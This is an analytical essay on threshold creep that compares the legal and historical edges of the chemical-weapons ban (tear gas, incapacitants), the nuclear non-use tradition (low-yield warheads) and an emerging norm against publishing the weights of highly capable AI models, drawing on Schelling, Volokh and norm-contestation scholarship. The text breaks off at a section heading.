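# Threshold creep: riot-control agents, incapacitants, low-yield nuclear weapons and open-weight AI models

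## The prohibitions at issue and the cases at their edges

Threshold creep occurs when a prohibition's effective limit moves through steps that each look too small to resist. People who worry about it are usually thinking of weapons at the edge of a ban or a taboo. A taboo is a prohibition that feels so absolute that nobody weighs the pros and cons of breaking it. Tear gas and knockout chemicals are edge cases for the ban on chemical weapons, and small nuclear warheads are edge cases for the practice, unbroken since 1945, of not using nuclear weapons in war. The worry is that if governments tolerate these cases, the limit will gradually move or disappear. A similar worry now applies to AI models that developers publish for anyone to download, because each release is slightly more capable than the last and none looks like the obvious place to stop.

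One borderline case comes from the war in Ukraine. On 20 September 2024, border guards at an observation post near the village of Illinka heard a drone approach and, a few minutes later, something land in their trench. The soldier who went to look found a silver canister about ten centimetres long. He smelled something pungent, began to salivate heavily and got out. His eyes watered for about five minutes and his nose stayed blocked for about twenty. Ukraine turned to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which implements the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), a treaty in force since 1997. Two laboratories independently found the tear gas CS in the canister and in the soil beside it (OPCW, 2024). The investigators did not try to establish where the gas came from (The Moscow Times, 2024).

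Riot police could lawfully have used the same tear gas on a crowd, but dropping it on soldiers in a trench was banned. Few breaches could be milder, since the one man affected recovered within half an hour. *Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine Tests Global Norms to Breaking Point*, published by the London defence think tank RUSI, nevertheless treated the find as a test of the wider prohibition. After a second find in the same region, the OPCW's Director-General also appealed to "the global norm against chemical weapons" (OPCW, 2025). Whether such alarm is warranted depends on whether tolerating tear gas in trenches raises the chance of something worse.

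### A ban that turns on purpose

OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* explains that the term covers far more than shells and bombs filled with poison. Article II of the Convention, which OPCW reproduces, defines a toxic chemical as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes. Every toxic chemical is a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a purpose the treaty permits and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment specifically designed to release such chemicals are also chemical weapons, even when stored separately from the chemicals.

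The permitted purposes fall under four heads:

- industry, agriculture, research, medicine and other peaceful work
- protection against toxic chemicals and chemical weapons
- military activities that do not depend on toxicity as a method of warfare
- law enforcement, "including domestic riot control purposes"

A water company that holds enough chlorine to disinfect a city's supply passes the test because its purpose is permitted and the quantity fits that purpose. Chlorine that an army puts in mortar rounds meets neither condition, so it is a chemical weapon. The quantity condition matters because a government can easily claim a permitted purpose. If it said its tear gas was for crowd control but stockpiled many times what its police could ever use, it would fail the test.

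Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. Its strength is that nobody can escape it by inventing a new compound. The treaty's lists of chemicals, called "schedules", exist to organize inspection, and a chemical that appears on none of them can still be a weapon. But the rule is generally not a bright line, meaning a rule whose breach is easy to recognize because it depends on kind (gas or no gas) rather than degree. An inspector can identify CS in a laboratory, but the rule also depends on what someone meant to do with it, which no laboratory test can establish.

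The drafters set a clearer rule for the battlefield. Under Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in the text hosted by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), each party "undertakes not to use riot control agents as a method of warfare". The ban applies regardless of how toxic the gas is or how many people it might spare. But Article II defines neither "method of warfare" nor "law enforcement", which leaves room to argue about whether the gas may be used against prisoners of war, in occupied towns or by peacekeepers facing a crowd.

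The separate clause has also led to a dispute over the legal status of tear gas. On one reading, riot-control agents fall outside the general definition and are subject only to the ban on use in war. But Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that, under the text, every riot-control agent is also a toxic chemical, so the purpose test applies to it. The wording supports them, because a chemical counts as toxic if it can cause "temporary incapacitation", and tear gas is meant to disable people temporarily. The OPCW also describes tear gas as a chemical weapon when a state uses it as a method of warfare. On this view, using the Illinka grenade counts as using a chemical weapon, not as a separate, lesser offence, and an army would be in breach merely by stocking such grenades for battle.

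### A tradition without a treaty

No treaty that binds the nuclear-armed states contains a comparable general ban on using nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limits who may acquire them and commits its parties to pursue disarmament. The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt in 2017, forbids both use and possession, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. Even so, no government has exploded a nuclear weapon in war since the bombing of Nagasaki. Scholars disagree about whether this is due to a taboo, a more pragmatic tradition in which leaders fear the precedent they would set, or fear of retaliation.

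The two prohibitions have different weaknesses. The chemical ban has a text, an inspectorate and a complaints procedure, but much of it depends on judgments about purpose. Nuclear non-use has no agreed text or inspectorate, but its content is very simple, since any nuclear explosion in war would end it.

### What makes each weapon borderline

A gray-zone category is a class of weapon or act whose coverage by a prohibition is disputed. Riot-control agents, incapacitants and low-yield nuclear weapons are all gray-zone categories, for different reasons.

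The treaty defines a riot-control agent as a chemical not listed in its schedules that rapidly produces "sensory irritation or disabling physical effects" which disappear soon after exposure ends. CS and pepper spray are familiar examples. These agents are a borderline case because their legality depends on the purpose of use. States may keep them for policing if they declare which types they hold, so a state can lawfully have the chemicals, canisters and trained personnel ready when a war begins.

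Incapacitants are chemicals meant to disable people by acting on the brain and nervous system. Treaty documents call them "central nervous system-acting chemicals", though the Convention itself never mentions them. They fall in the gray zone because of a doubtful claim that they do not kill. OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), a decision of the treaty's member states, drew on scientific advice that these chemicals do more than irritate the senses for a time and can have a very low safety margin as an aerosol. The margin is low, the advisers said, because the cloud spreads unevenly, people respond differently, and the user needs the effect to come fast. A release large enough to disable an armed man by the door within seconds may stop the breathing of a frail person next to the vent. The member states concluded that aerosol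 use does not count as law enforcement under the treaty. Their decision came nearly two decades after Russian forces pumped such a chemical into a Moscow theater and killed many of the hostages they meant to save.

Low-yield nuclear weapons are distinguished from other nuclear weapons by their smaller explosive force, but there is no agreed limit. The term covers yields from a fraction of a kiloton (a kiloton equals a thousand tons of TNT) to the low tens of kilotons, a range that includes the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima, at about 15 kilotons. The American B61-12 bomb reportedly has settings of 0.3, 1.5, 10 and 50 kilotons, so the same bomb is low-yield on one setting and arguably not on another. Nobody disputes that these are nuclear weapons, and they have no lawful peacetime use comparable to the use of tear gas in policing. They are borderline only for someone who objects to nuclear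 weapons because of the scale of the killing, and who might therefore accept a small, accurate strike on a remote military target. Someone who holds the taboo would consider that strike as forbidden as any other nuclear strike.

### Open-weight models and a norm still in formation

An AI model's weights are the numerical values it learns in training. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights so that anyone can download, inspect, modify and run the model, from closed-weight models, which stay with the company and which outsiders usually reach through an online service. Open-weight is a narrower term than open-source, because developers who publish weights often withhold the training data and some of the code. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025)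 stresses that nobody can recall weights once they are published, and that users can remove built-in safeguards by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on data they choose.

A weight-release norm would be a shared expectation that developers do not publish the weights of models above some level of dangerous capability. Such a norm is at most emerging. Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard in mid-2025 and observed that one company could freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release.

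In December 2026 DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known for giving its models away, set conditions for doing so. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company will not publish weights in its highest risk tier without documented evidence of a safety margin below its own red lines. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological harm, manipulation and loss of control. This is a real commitment from a company whose commercial identity is built on openness, but the rule applies only to DeepSeek, which can rewrite it, and it did not withdraw any particular model.

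Governments have not supplied the missing standard. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, noted that Xi Jinping had called in one speech for both openness and "security and controllability", and concluded that Beijing had not yet decided how to balance them. The Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) reported that by October a Chinese proposal for export controls had raised fears that the supply of open models might stop.

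Restraint alone does not show that a norm exists, either. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* attributes the leading American laboratories' refusal to publish even their older models partly to fear of distillation, the training of a cheaper model to imitate a better one. A company that keeps its weights private to protect its business may publish them when the business changes. The analogy with the weapons cases is therefore loose, because the chemical ban and the nuclear tradition could erode, whereas a norm against publishing weights might never form.

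### Possession, use and publication

Arguments about erosion often don't distinguish between limits on holding something, using it and making it available to everyone, and these limits differ a good deal from case to case. The CWC covers the first two, as well as transfer, which is close to the third. NACWC's *Information About the Convention*, from India's national authority for the treaty, quotes the ban on stockpiling or retaining chemical weapons and on transferring them "directly or indirectly" to anyone. Canada's implementing law, published by Justice Canada, also lists possession and transfer separately from use, and has another provision against riot-control agents as a method of warfare.

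| | Possession | Use | Transfer or publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Banned | Banned | Banned |
| Riot-control agents | Lawful for policing | Lawful in policing, banned as a method of warfare | Lawful for permitted purposes |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them; the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes five | No general treaty ban on the nuclear-armed states; a tradition of non-use | The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids transfer |
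| Highly capable AI models | Generally lawful | Generally lawful, with some regulation | No shared standard |

For AI models, the disputed line is publication. Exame's *IA chinesa pode barrar o download de suas tecnologias mais avançadas* (2026) reported that under DeepSeek's policy, approval to offer a model through its website or programming interface does not authorize publishing the files. The distinction matters because a company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, close accounts or switch the system off. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) states that developers lose control after publication.

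This makes publishing a model different from using a borderline weapon. An army that fires tear gas can later stop, and its adversaries gain a precedent but no new weapons. A developer that publishes a model immediately and permanently lets everyone have and use it. But publication causes harm only if someone misuses the model, and most people who download one will not.

### What creep predicts, and what its rivals predict

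As a prediction, threshold creep has four steps, which must happen in order. First, borderline use becomes routine. Second, the same actors, or others who cite the earlier cases, move on to graver use. Third, reactions weaken, so that an act which once brought protests and sanctions brings a statement of concern. Finally, someone redraws the line, in a military manual, a legal opinion or a treaty interpretation, to fit what has already happened. If a government uses nerve gas first and tear gas years later, tolerance of tear gas cannot have led to the use of nerve gas.

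Borderline use can be followed by at least three outcomes other than creep. It may continue for decades without leading to anything graver, because people see a real difference between tear gas and sarin and act on it. An ugly episode may move governments to bring the borderline case back under the ban. Or the ban may fail for reasons unrelated to its edges, for instance because a desperate government with a powerful protector expects no punishment. This last outcome is easy to mistake for creep, since both end with the forbidden weapon in use. Telling them apart requires evidence of whether those who committed the graver act relied on the milder precedent, and whether outsiders had by then grown used to it.

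Critics of the creep argument rightly object that when nothing worse has happened, a believer can always reply that it has not happened yet. That reply is hard to defend after a century of tear gas in war and eight decades of small nuclear warheads, but not after only a few years of open-weight releases.

No single kind of evidence settles the question. Theories of norms explain how an exception might weaken a rule or protect it, but a plausible mechanism may rarely operate. Case histories can establish the order of events and what officials said at the time, but there are few cases, and wars change many things at once. Surveys, war games and laboratory studies can isolate the effect of a small step, although participants are considering choices they will never face. Company policies show what developers say they will withhold and how they measure danger. Release records show what developers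 actually published as capability rose, but usually not why.

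## Theories of how exceptions weaken or protect a rule

### Why "no gas" is easier to keep than "some gas"

The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic reason to distrust small exceptions in *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on how states bargain through threats and violence. Isegoria's blog post *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026) reprints long passages from it. Schelling asked why the European armies of the Second World War did not use gas. Their governments had signed the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which outlawed chemical agents in war, but the only way to enforce it was to threaten to use gas in return. He thought the Protocol merely gave both sides an agreement they could keep if they wanted to.

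Enemies at war can seldom negotiate, so each side has to guess which limits the other will respect, and it shows its own limits mainly by what it does. Schelling argued that a limit must then be simple enough for both sides to arrive at it separately. A ban on all gas is simple enough, but allowing some gas raises the questions of how much, where and in what circumstances. An army might use gas only against soldiers, only in defense, only in shells or only after a warning. Some of these rules might have been more sensible than a complete ban, or fairer to the weaker side. But a general whose trench has just been gassed cannot tell which rule the enemy means to follow, and if the two sides guess differently, they may end up with no limit at all.

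Schelling thought the same held for nuclear weapons. If a government may use ten, why not eleven? If it may use them only when desperate, how desperate must it be? He imagined a single strike on the bridges over the Yalu, the river between China and North Korea, and expected planners to find a second target almost as compelling, and then a third. He also asked why a one-kiloton nuclear bomb should differ from the same explosive force delivered by ordinary bombs, and answered that everybody knows it does. His argument rested on expectations: if commanders believe that a war becomes far more dangerous after the first nuclear explosion, they will hesitate to cause one, whatever the reason for their belief. Krepon's *Tom Schelling, Mini-Nukes and the Nuclear Taboo* quotes a later passage where Schelling wrote that nuclear weapons had become "a breed apart", whatever their size.

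Past restraint also encourages further restraint. Schelling observed that if the United States had wanted to be free to use nuclear weapons whenever convenient, it would have had a strong case for using them in Korea even without a military need, because that would have made them ordinary. When President Johnson said in 1964 that no nation had used the atom against another for "nineteen peril-filled years", Schelling thought those nineteen years were part of the reason for continued restraint. When Schelling (2005) gave his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the period of non-use had reached six decades.

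Schelling's argument concerns bargains that enemies reach without talking, though many people take it to mean that any exception is dangerous. In the passages that Isegoria reprints, he also noted that the belligerents largely followed the Geneva conventions on prisoners, open cities and hospital markings, despite their detail. Diplomats had worked out the details beforehand, and in wartime the belligerents could either accept the existing text or have no agreement. A complicated rule can therefore hold if all sides have the same document.

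The Chemical Weapons Convention is a document of this kind, and its rule on the battlefield is still "no gas". Schelling's difficulty returns in cases the wording doesn't settle, such as when soldiers police an occupied town. The difficulty is more serious for AI models. A company either has or hasn't published a model's weights, but a norm against publishing models above some level of capability draws its line by degree, and developers have no shared document that specifies where the line is.

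### Four ways a first step can lead to a second

Schelling explained why a line of degree is hard to hold but said less about how people come to cross it. The American law professor Eugene Volokh took up that question in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), defining a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which you might like, materially raises the chance that other people will bring about decision B, which you oppose. The slope can exist even when a clever person can tell A from B, because other people may not stop at the difference.

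Volokh conceded that slides are unlikely if voters are well informed and have firm, "single-peaked" preferences, meaning that each has a favorite policy and likes others less the further they lie from it. If B were unpopular among such voters, it would stay unpopular whether or not A was adopted. His mechanisms depend on real people not meeting these conditions. His examples come mostly from American domestic politics, so applying them to armies and treaties takes some guesswork.

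One policy can make a further one easier to carry out. If a government doesn't know who owns guns, confiscating them means searching every home, which is expensive and infuriates even people who own none. Once owners have registered, police can search only the homes of those who refuse to hand their guns over. Some voters who rejected confiscation for those reasons may now support it, although their values have not changed. Volokh pointed out that confiscation did follow registration in England, New York City and Australia, but admitted that nobody can be sure registration helped to cause it.

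An army that has bought launchers and trained troops for tear gas may then find a harsher chemical cheaper to adopt. To show that this happened, a historian would need evidence that the later program reused the earlier one's equipment or units, and that planners had previously rejected the harsher chemical as too expensive or difficult. If the army built everything afresh, lower costs are a poor explanation for the change.

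**Changed attitudes.** Most people haven't worked out a view on questions such as how far a police search should go, so they treat existing law as a hint about what is right. Volokh cited a survey in which support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43% to 57% when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. He expected the effect to be strongest when people have weak opinions, trust the institution and find the question complicated.

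*Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes*, a blog version of the argument on The Volokh Conspiracy, points out that what people infer from a rule depends on why they think it exists. People who think the treaty allows tear gas because it rarely kills may be equally tolerant of a knockout chemical that supposedly saves lives, while those who think the treaty allows it because policing is not war have no reason to be. If opinion shifted after people learned of the exception, or if officials defended the graver weapon by citing acceptance of the milder one, that would be good evidence that tolerance spreads this way.

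A series of small changes may pass where the whole change, proposed at once, would have failed, partly because small changes escape attention. Volokh's example is a ban on .50-caliber rifles, which few Americans own. Most people would care little about it. They have limited time for politics, and journalists prefer new stories to the sixth or seventh step in an old one. Some voters defer to experts on small matters, and others don't want to look like extremists for opposing them.

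The sign to look for is a reaction that stays flat or shrinks as the total departure from the old rule grows. Researchers would also have to show that the same audience would have resisted the whole change at once, which is hard to do outside a laboratory. Volokh noted that five small steps may draw more attention than one large one on subjects that are already controversial, such as abortion. Chemical weapons may be such a subject, since the grenade at Illinka led to an international investigation even though its effects were mild.

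**Political momentum.** In 1991 the House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun-control measure, and Representative Charles Schumer declared that the gun lobby's "stranglehold" on Congress was broken. Legislators don't know how many votes they will lose by defying a lobby, so they learn more about that risk when the lobby is defeated. Some may then vote for the next gun-control measure without having changed their minds about guns.

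Governments similarly have to estimate whether anyone will punish a violation. Signs of momentum would include a government that still dislikes the graver act but stops resisting it, or private records where a would-be violator remarks on how little happened to the last one. This evidence supports threshold creep only if the violator drew the lesson from the borderline case, because an unpunished nerve-gas attack would be even more encouraging than an unpunished tear-gas grenade. Winning can also weaken a movement. Donations to American anti-alcohol groups fell sharply after Prohibition began, partly because prominent supporters thought they had already won.

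Volokh described other routes, one of which applies directly to "some gas". A middle position may be too burdensome to apply, since officials must examine the facts of every case and will sometimes get them wrong. His example, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Administration Cost Slippery Slopes*, is the US Supreme Court, which came within one vote of abolishing the obscenity exception to free speech, partly because the test for obscenity was so hard to administer. Abolishing that exception would have strengthened the general rule protecting speech. A confusing allowance for tear gas could likewise lead governments to tighten the ban.

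### Taboos and their edges

Schelling and Volokh mostly describe people who calculate, even if with poor information. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald thought this left out much of what restrains governments. In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), Price asked why gas in particular became illegitimate when other weapons were just as cruel. After the First World War, its defenders could argue that it killed fewer people than high explosives. Price's explanation was that gas had inherited an old disgust at poison, and that governments had singled it out at the Hague conference of 1899, before anyone had used it on a large scale. On this account, people object more to the kind of weapon than to the harm it does on a particular occasion.

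Tannenwald argued similarly that revulsion at Hiroshima and Nagasaki grew into a shared understanding that nuclear weapons are illegitimate. In this account, leaders either came to believe this themselves or feared a public that did, and the resulting taboo makes a small nuclear weapon as unacceptable as a large one. Other explanations of why states have not used nuclear weapons since 1945, such as fear of retaliation, can lead to different predictions about small, precise warheads.

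Taboo theory has mixed implications for borderline cases. If people reject gas without weighing its costs and benefits, a less deadly gas should not tempt them. But officials who argue that a certain chemical is humane have begun to weigh them, even if they eventually decide against using it. Signs of erosion could therefore appear in officials' arguments well before anyone uses the weapon. The taboo could also survive a violation if an army's use of the weapon provokes enough disgust.

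Scholars disagree about whether a taboo can have exceptions. Harald Müller has written that a taboo prohibits something in all circumstances. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery allow for exceptions, noting that most people hold a taboo against killing but still accept killing in self-defense. Müller's definition settles the argument about creep in advance, because a single accepted exception means there is no taboo. Carpenter and Montgomery's usage is more helpful here because it leaves open which exceptions a taboo can survive.

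### Dispute without decay

Norm contestation is open or tacit dispute over what a norm means, where it applies or whether it should hold. Stimmer's *The Politics of International Norms* treats it as a regular feature of international politics. Governments usually face several norms at once and argue about which one fits. A president may weigh the taboo on nuclear use against the duty to defend the country, and an advocate of more accurate warheads may appeal to the protection of civilians. Early work on the weapons taboos acknowledged that people contest them and only sometimes follow them without thinking.

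If dispute is normal, an argument about tear gas is not in itself a sign that the chemical weapons ban is failing, and it might even help the ban. *The Link between Contestation and Norm Robustness*, a notice from the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, describes a lively debate over whether contestation inherently weakens norms or reinforces them by bringing them back into use.

Contestation can also change a norm substantially. Simon Pratt traces how drones and precision weapons unsettled the norm against assassination. Once a government could strike one person accurately and at little risk to itself, supporters could defend targeted killing as self-defense that spared civilians, without arguing that assassination was good. Advocates of a "humane" chemical or a "precise" nuclear warhead could likewise appeal to other accepted norms. On Pratt's account, however, new technology made this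 defense possible, so the case does not show that tolerating small breaches leads to large ones.

Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018), in *Things We Lost in the Fire*, distinguished harmless disputes over a norm from damaging ones. The working-paper version separates disputes over whether a norm applies to a situation from disputes over whether it is valid. For example, a government that says its police fired CS gas to stop a prison riot still accepts the ban on gas in war, while one that calls the ban obsolete disputes its validity. The paper concludes that disputes over application leave the norm itself unquestioned, while prolonged disputes over validity often weaken it.

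*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) examined this claim across contemporary and historical cases. Norms tended to weaken when challengers attacked their core claims, and stayed robust when challengers disputed only how they applied, provided the dispute did not become permanent. Challengers in the contemporary cases moved on to attacking a norm's validity when they thought international institutions had treated them unfairly, while in the historical cases the challengers' relative power mattered more.

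Disputes over a rule do not always spread, even when a powerful state starts them. *Contestation from Within* (Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff, 2024) compares American challenges to the ban on torture with African challenges to the duty to prosecute international crimes. The American challenge did not affect the wider human rights regime, while the African one grew more radical and became a challenge to international criminal accountability more broadly. The study attributes much of the difference to frustration caused by the more hierarchical system to which the duty to prosecute belonged.

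The distinction between application and validity is useful, but it could miss threshold creep. A government might describe its use of gas as policing in a prison, then in an occupied town, and then in a trench. It would never deny that the ban is valid, yet the ban would cover less each time. The proviso about permanent disputes partly addresses this problem, although it is hard to know in advance whether a dispute will become permanent. A more practical test is what a government does after losing the argument. If it accepts the stricter reading and changes its conduct, the dispute was about application. If it carries on under another label, it is probably rejecting the rule without admitting it.

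### How an exception could protect a ban

An exception may also protect a ban by allowing more governments to join it. Suppose that several governments are willing to give up nerve gas but insist on keeping tear gas for their police. They would not sign a treaty without exceptions, and inspectors would have no access to their arsenals. Allowing police use is a small concession that lets these governments join and brings their nerve gas, the weapon that most worries the drafters, under the ban.

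The exception for riot-control agents may go on helping the treaty after it takes effect, because it gives officials a lawful way to handle riots and prison revolts that the negotiators didn't foresee. If the treaty forbade even mild chemicals, officials would have to either break it or use something worse, such as bullets. Each breach would make the treaty look less realistic and the next breach easier to excuse.

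Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner formalized this argument for trade in a 2001 article on the design of trade institutions. They modeled governments that cannot predict how hard domestic interests will press them for protection. In their model, an escape clause, which lets a government suspend its obligations for a time, made agreements easier to reach and more durable, provided that using it carried a penalty. If the penalty is too small, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. If it is too large, a government under severe pressure may abandon the agreement. The comparison with weapons is imperfect because a gas attack, unlike a tariff, cannot be reversed.

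Volokh's article is mainly about the dangers of first steps, but it also supports the view that exceptions can protect a rule. He noted that refusing a small first step can provoke a backlash that brings about the larger change its opponents feared. He also argued that a firm limit on later steps makes small concessions safer, since voters who trust the courts to block a total gun ban can accept modest gun controls. Similarly, the Chemical Weapons Convention's separate ban on using riot-control agents in battle makes police use less worrying. Volokh added that a compromise in which both sides gain something leaves no clear winner, and so creates less momentum for the next demand.

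An exception can work this way only if other governments can see where it ends and it does not become a cover for forbidden activity. Tear gas only partly meets these conditions, because an army could borrow police stocks and trained users in wartime. The exception for police use may therefore reduce the pressure to break the ban while also making it easier to break.

There would be good evidence for the protective effect if negotiating records showed that a state would have stayed out of the treaty without an exception, and the state then used that exception for years without asking for more. A state that won one exception and soon demanded another would be evidence against it. The argument applies only to exceptions that governments negotiate openly, because overlooking a breach, such as tear gas dropped into a trench, gains no signatures and sets no agreed limit.

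### From "could" to "will"

In 1960 the novelist C. P. Snow said on the front page of the *New York Times* that thermonuclear war within the decade was a "mathematical certainty" unless the nuclear powers drastically reduced their arsenals. Schelling recalled that nobody seemed to find this extravagant. Snow had treated a possible war as certain to happen without those reductions. The powers did not make them, and no thermonuclear war occurred that decade.

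Slippery-slope arguments often overestimate how likely the final outcome is. In *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, Rizzo and Whitman claim only that accepting one argument makes the next more likely to succeed, which may still leave it unlikely. A whole chain of steps is less likely than any one of them. If each of the four steps of threshold creep had a 70% chance of following the one before, the chance of all four happening would be about 24%.

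It also matters what would happen otherwise. Let $b$ be the benefit of tolerating a borderline case and $c$ the harm of the graver outcome. Let $p_1$ be the probability of that outcome if governments tolerate the case, and $p_0$ the probability if they refuse. Refusal is the better choice when

$$(p_1 - p_0)\,c > b.$$

People who warn of a slide often show only that $p_1$ is above zero, but the decision depends on the difference between $p_1$ and $p_0$. When $c$ is very large, a tiny difference is enough to justify refusal. If tolerating something raised the chance of a war that kills a million people by one in a thousand, the expected toll would be a thousand deaths, so it can be reasonable to worry about a nuclear slide on thin evidence. But if refusal causes a backlash or keeps states out of a treaty, $p_0$ may be larger, and allowing the exception would then reduce the expected harm.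 A plausible story about a slide cannot establish which probability is larger.

One weak argument against slippery-slope reasoning is that a society able to stop now will also be able to stop later. Volokh fairly replied that it may still be able to stop but no longer want to, although this again shows only that a slide is possible. He would have liked to illustrate his mechanisms with case studies, but wrote that it is generally very hard to tell whether the first change caused the second or the second would have happened anyway. He also suggested studying cases where a slide seemed plausible but never happened. Such cases attract less notice than famous slides, so a list of remembered examples will make exceptions look more dangerous than they are.

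## Case history: riot-control agents in war, 1914 to 2026

Armies began using tear gas in the first weeks of the First World War, so riot-control agents have a longer record in battle than the other gray-zone weapons. Lethal gas followed in that war and in several later ones, and people who fear threshold creep usually have those wars in mind. In Vietnam, however, American forces used tear gas on a very large scale and never went on to use lethal gas. For most of the twentieth century, governments disagreed about whether using tear gas in war was legal.

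### From the Geneva Protocol to the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 prohibited the use in war of "asphyxiating, poisonous or other gases". Its English and French texts are equally official but differ slightly. The English "other gases" could mean any gas, including tear gas. The French text uses *similaires* ("similar") instead of "other", which a lawyer could take to mean only gases that resemble the asphyxiating and poisonous kinds.

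In 1930 the British government told a disarmament commission in Geneva that it read the Protocol as covering tear gas, and France and several other governments agreed. The American delegate, Hugh Gibson, objected that many governments would hesitate to give up the wartime use of a gas that their police used on their own people. The United States had signed but not ratified the Protocol. The disagreement remained unresolved, and some forty years later *CBW and the Law of War*, a volume from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), still discussed how far the Protocol applied to non-lethal chemicals.

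By then the war in Vietnam had made the question urgent. In December 1969 the UN General Assembly declared that the Protocol's rules covered any chemical used in international conflicts for its direct toxic effects on people, animals or plants. That wording included the tear gas and herbicides that American forces were using. Eighty states voted for the resolution, which was not legally binding, and 36 abstained. Only the United States, Australia and Portugal voted against it, and the first two had troops in Vietnam.

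Britain moved the other way a few weeks later. In February 1970 the foreign secretary, Michael Stewart, told Parliament that CS was less harmful than the tear gases of 1930 and that the Protocol therefore did not cover it. Police in Northern Ireland had begun firing CS at rioters the previous August. This is a fairly clear example of the last step in threshold creep, since the practice changed first and the government then reinterpreted the rule to fit. The new interpretation did not last, because Britain later joined the CWC, which bans even the mildest riot-control agents in battle.

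The United States meanwhile tightened its policy on deadlier chemicals but not on tear gas. In November 1969 President Nixon reaffirmed that the country would not be the first to use lethal chemical weapons and extended the pledge to incapacitants. The *Annual Review of US Chemical Warfare and Biological Research Programs* (1970), an internal government document, noted that the pledge did not cover riot-control agents or herbicides. Nixon sent the Geneva Protocol to the Senate on that understanding. Senators objected to the exemption and held up ratification for more than four years, until President Ford offered a compromise.

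That compromise was an order still in force today. Ford (1975), in *Executive Order 11850*, pledged that American forces would not be the first to use tear gas and similar agents in a war, but made an exception for "defensive military modes to save lives". The order lists four examples:

- riots in areas under direct American control, including riots by prisoners of war
- attacks in which the enemy uses civilians as a screen
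- rescues of downed aircrew or escaping prisoners in isolated areas
- protection of convoys behind the front from rioters, terrorists and paramilitaries

The list begins with "such as", so a president could add to it. But the order also requires advance presidential approval for any use in war, a provision quoted in Arms Control Law's *'Tear-gas': authorised at home, banned in war?* (2020). Five weeks after Ford signed the order, American aircraft dropped tear gas under the exception on the *Mayaguez*, a merchant ship that Cambodian forces had seized, before marines boarded it.

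The negotiators of the CWC, who finished in 1992, faced the same disagreement. Many governments wanted to keep tear gas off the battlefield, and nobody wanted to take it away from the police. The treaty they agreed on bans riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but permits their use for law enforcement, including domestic riot control. It regulates what an army does with the gas and leaves the police free to own it. Kastan (2012), in *The Chemical Weapons Convention and Riot Control Agents*, calls this a "methods" approach to arms control and argues for its advantages.

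Soldiers may not use tear gas in battle against people they may lawfully shoot, partly because the gas can make killing easier. Fernando Arias, then head of the OPCW, said in *Statement by the Director-General on Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2024) that tear gas in war can force soldiers out of their trenches "to be shot by the enemy". Police, by contrast, use it to end a confrontation. Another reason for the ban is that soldiers under a cloud of gas can't tell which gas it is and may respond with something worse, which is close to Schelling's worry about allowing "some gas".

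### What "method of warfare" leaves open

Almost everyone accepts that guards who use tear gas to stop a riot in a prisoner-of-war camp are policing. Dropping it into an enemy trench is warfare. Cases between these two are harder to classify, such as when gunmen advance behind a crowd of villagers and the defending soldiers can fire either bullets or tear gas. Gas would probably save some of the villagers, but it would also be a weapon against enemy fighters in the middle of a battle.

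The American view is that gas soldiers use defensively and to save lives is not a method of warfare. The opposing view is that the treaty makes no exception for good motives, and that gas used to help win a fight is a method of warfare. The Clinton administration initially accepted much of the opposing view. In 1994 it told the Senate that other governments understood the treaty to prohibit tear gas where fighters and civilians were mixed together, even for humanitarian purposes. That reading would have prohibited two of Ford's four examples, the human screen and the rescue of aircrew.

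When the Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, it required the president to certify that the United States could still use riot-control agents, even against combatants, in certain peacekeeping operations and in conflicts to which the country was not a party. It also barred the president from altering or eliminating Ford's order, which, as Arms Control Law emphasizes, fixed the policy in place. The treaty forbids reservations to its articles, so the Senate's conditions bind the American president but do not change the country's obligations to other members.

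Nothing on the scale of Vietnam has followed in the half-century since Ford signed the order, although this exception might seem a likely place for creep to begin because one government granted it to itself without negotiating it with the treaty's other members. In 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld complained to Congress that the rules on riot-control agents were a straitjacket. The need for a president's personal approval may be part of the reason large-scale use has not returned, because a field commander can't widen the exception a little at a time.

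The rules on stocks are looser. States must declare which riot-control agents they hold, but the University of Navarra's *The Use of Riot Control Agents* (2026) points out that they need not declare how much they have, who holds it or how they would deliver it. Without that information, other governments can hardly check whether the quantity fits the permitted purpose, as the treaty requires. *Biological and Chemical Security After COVID-19* (Shang, Novossiolova and colleagues, 2021) urged the treaty's members to agree on which means of delivery are prohibited. An agreed list would let inspectors object to a military munition before anyone used it, even if it contained the same chemical as a police canister.

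### Wars in which lethal gas came later

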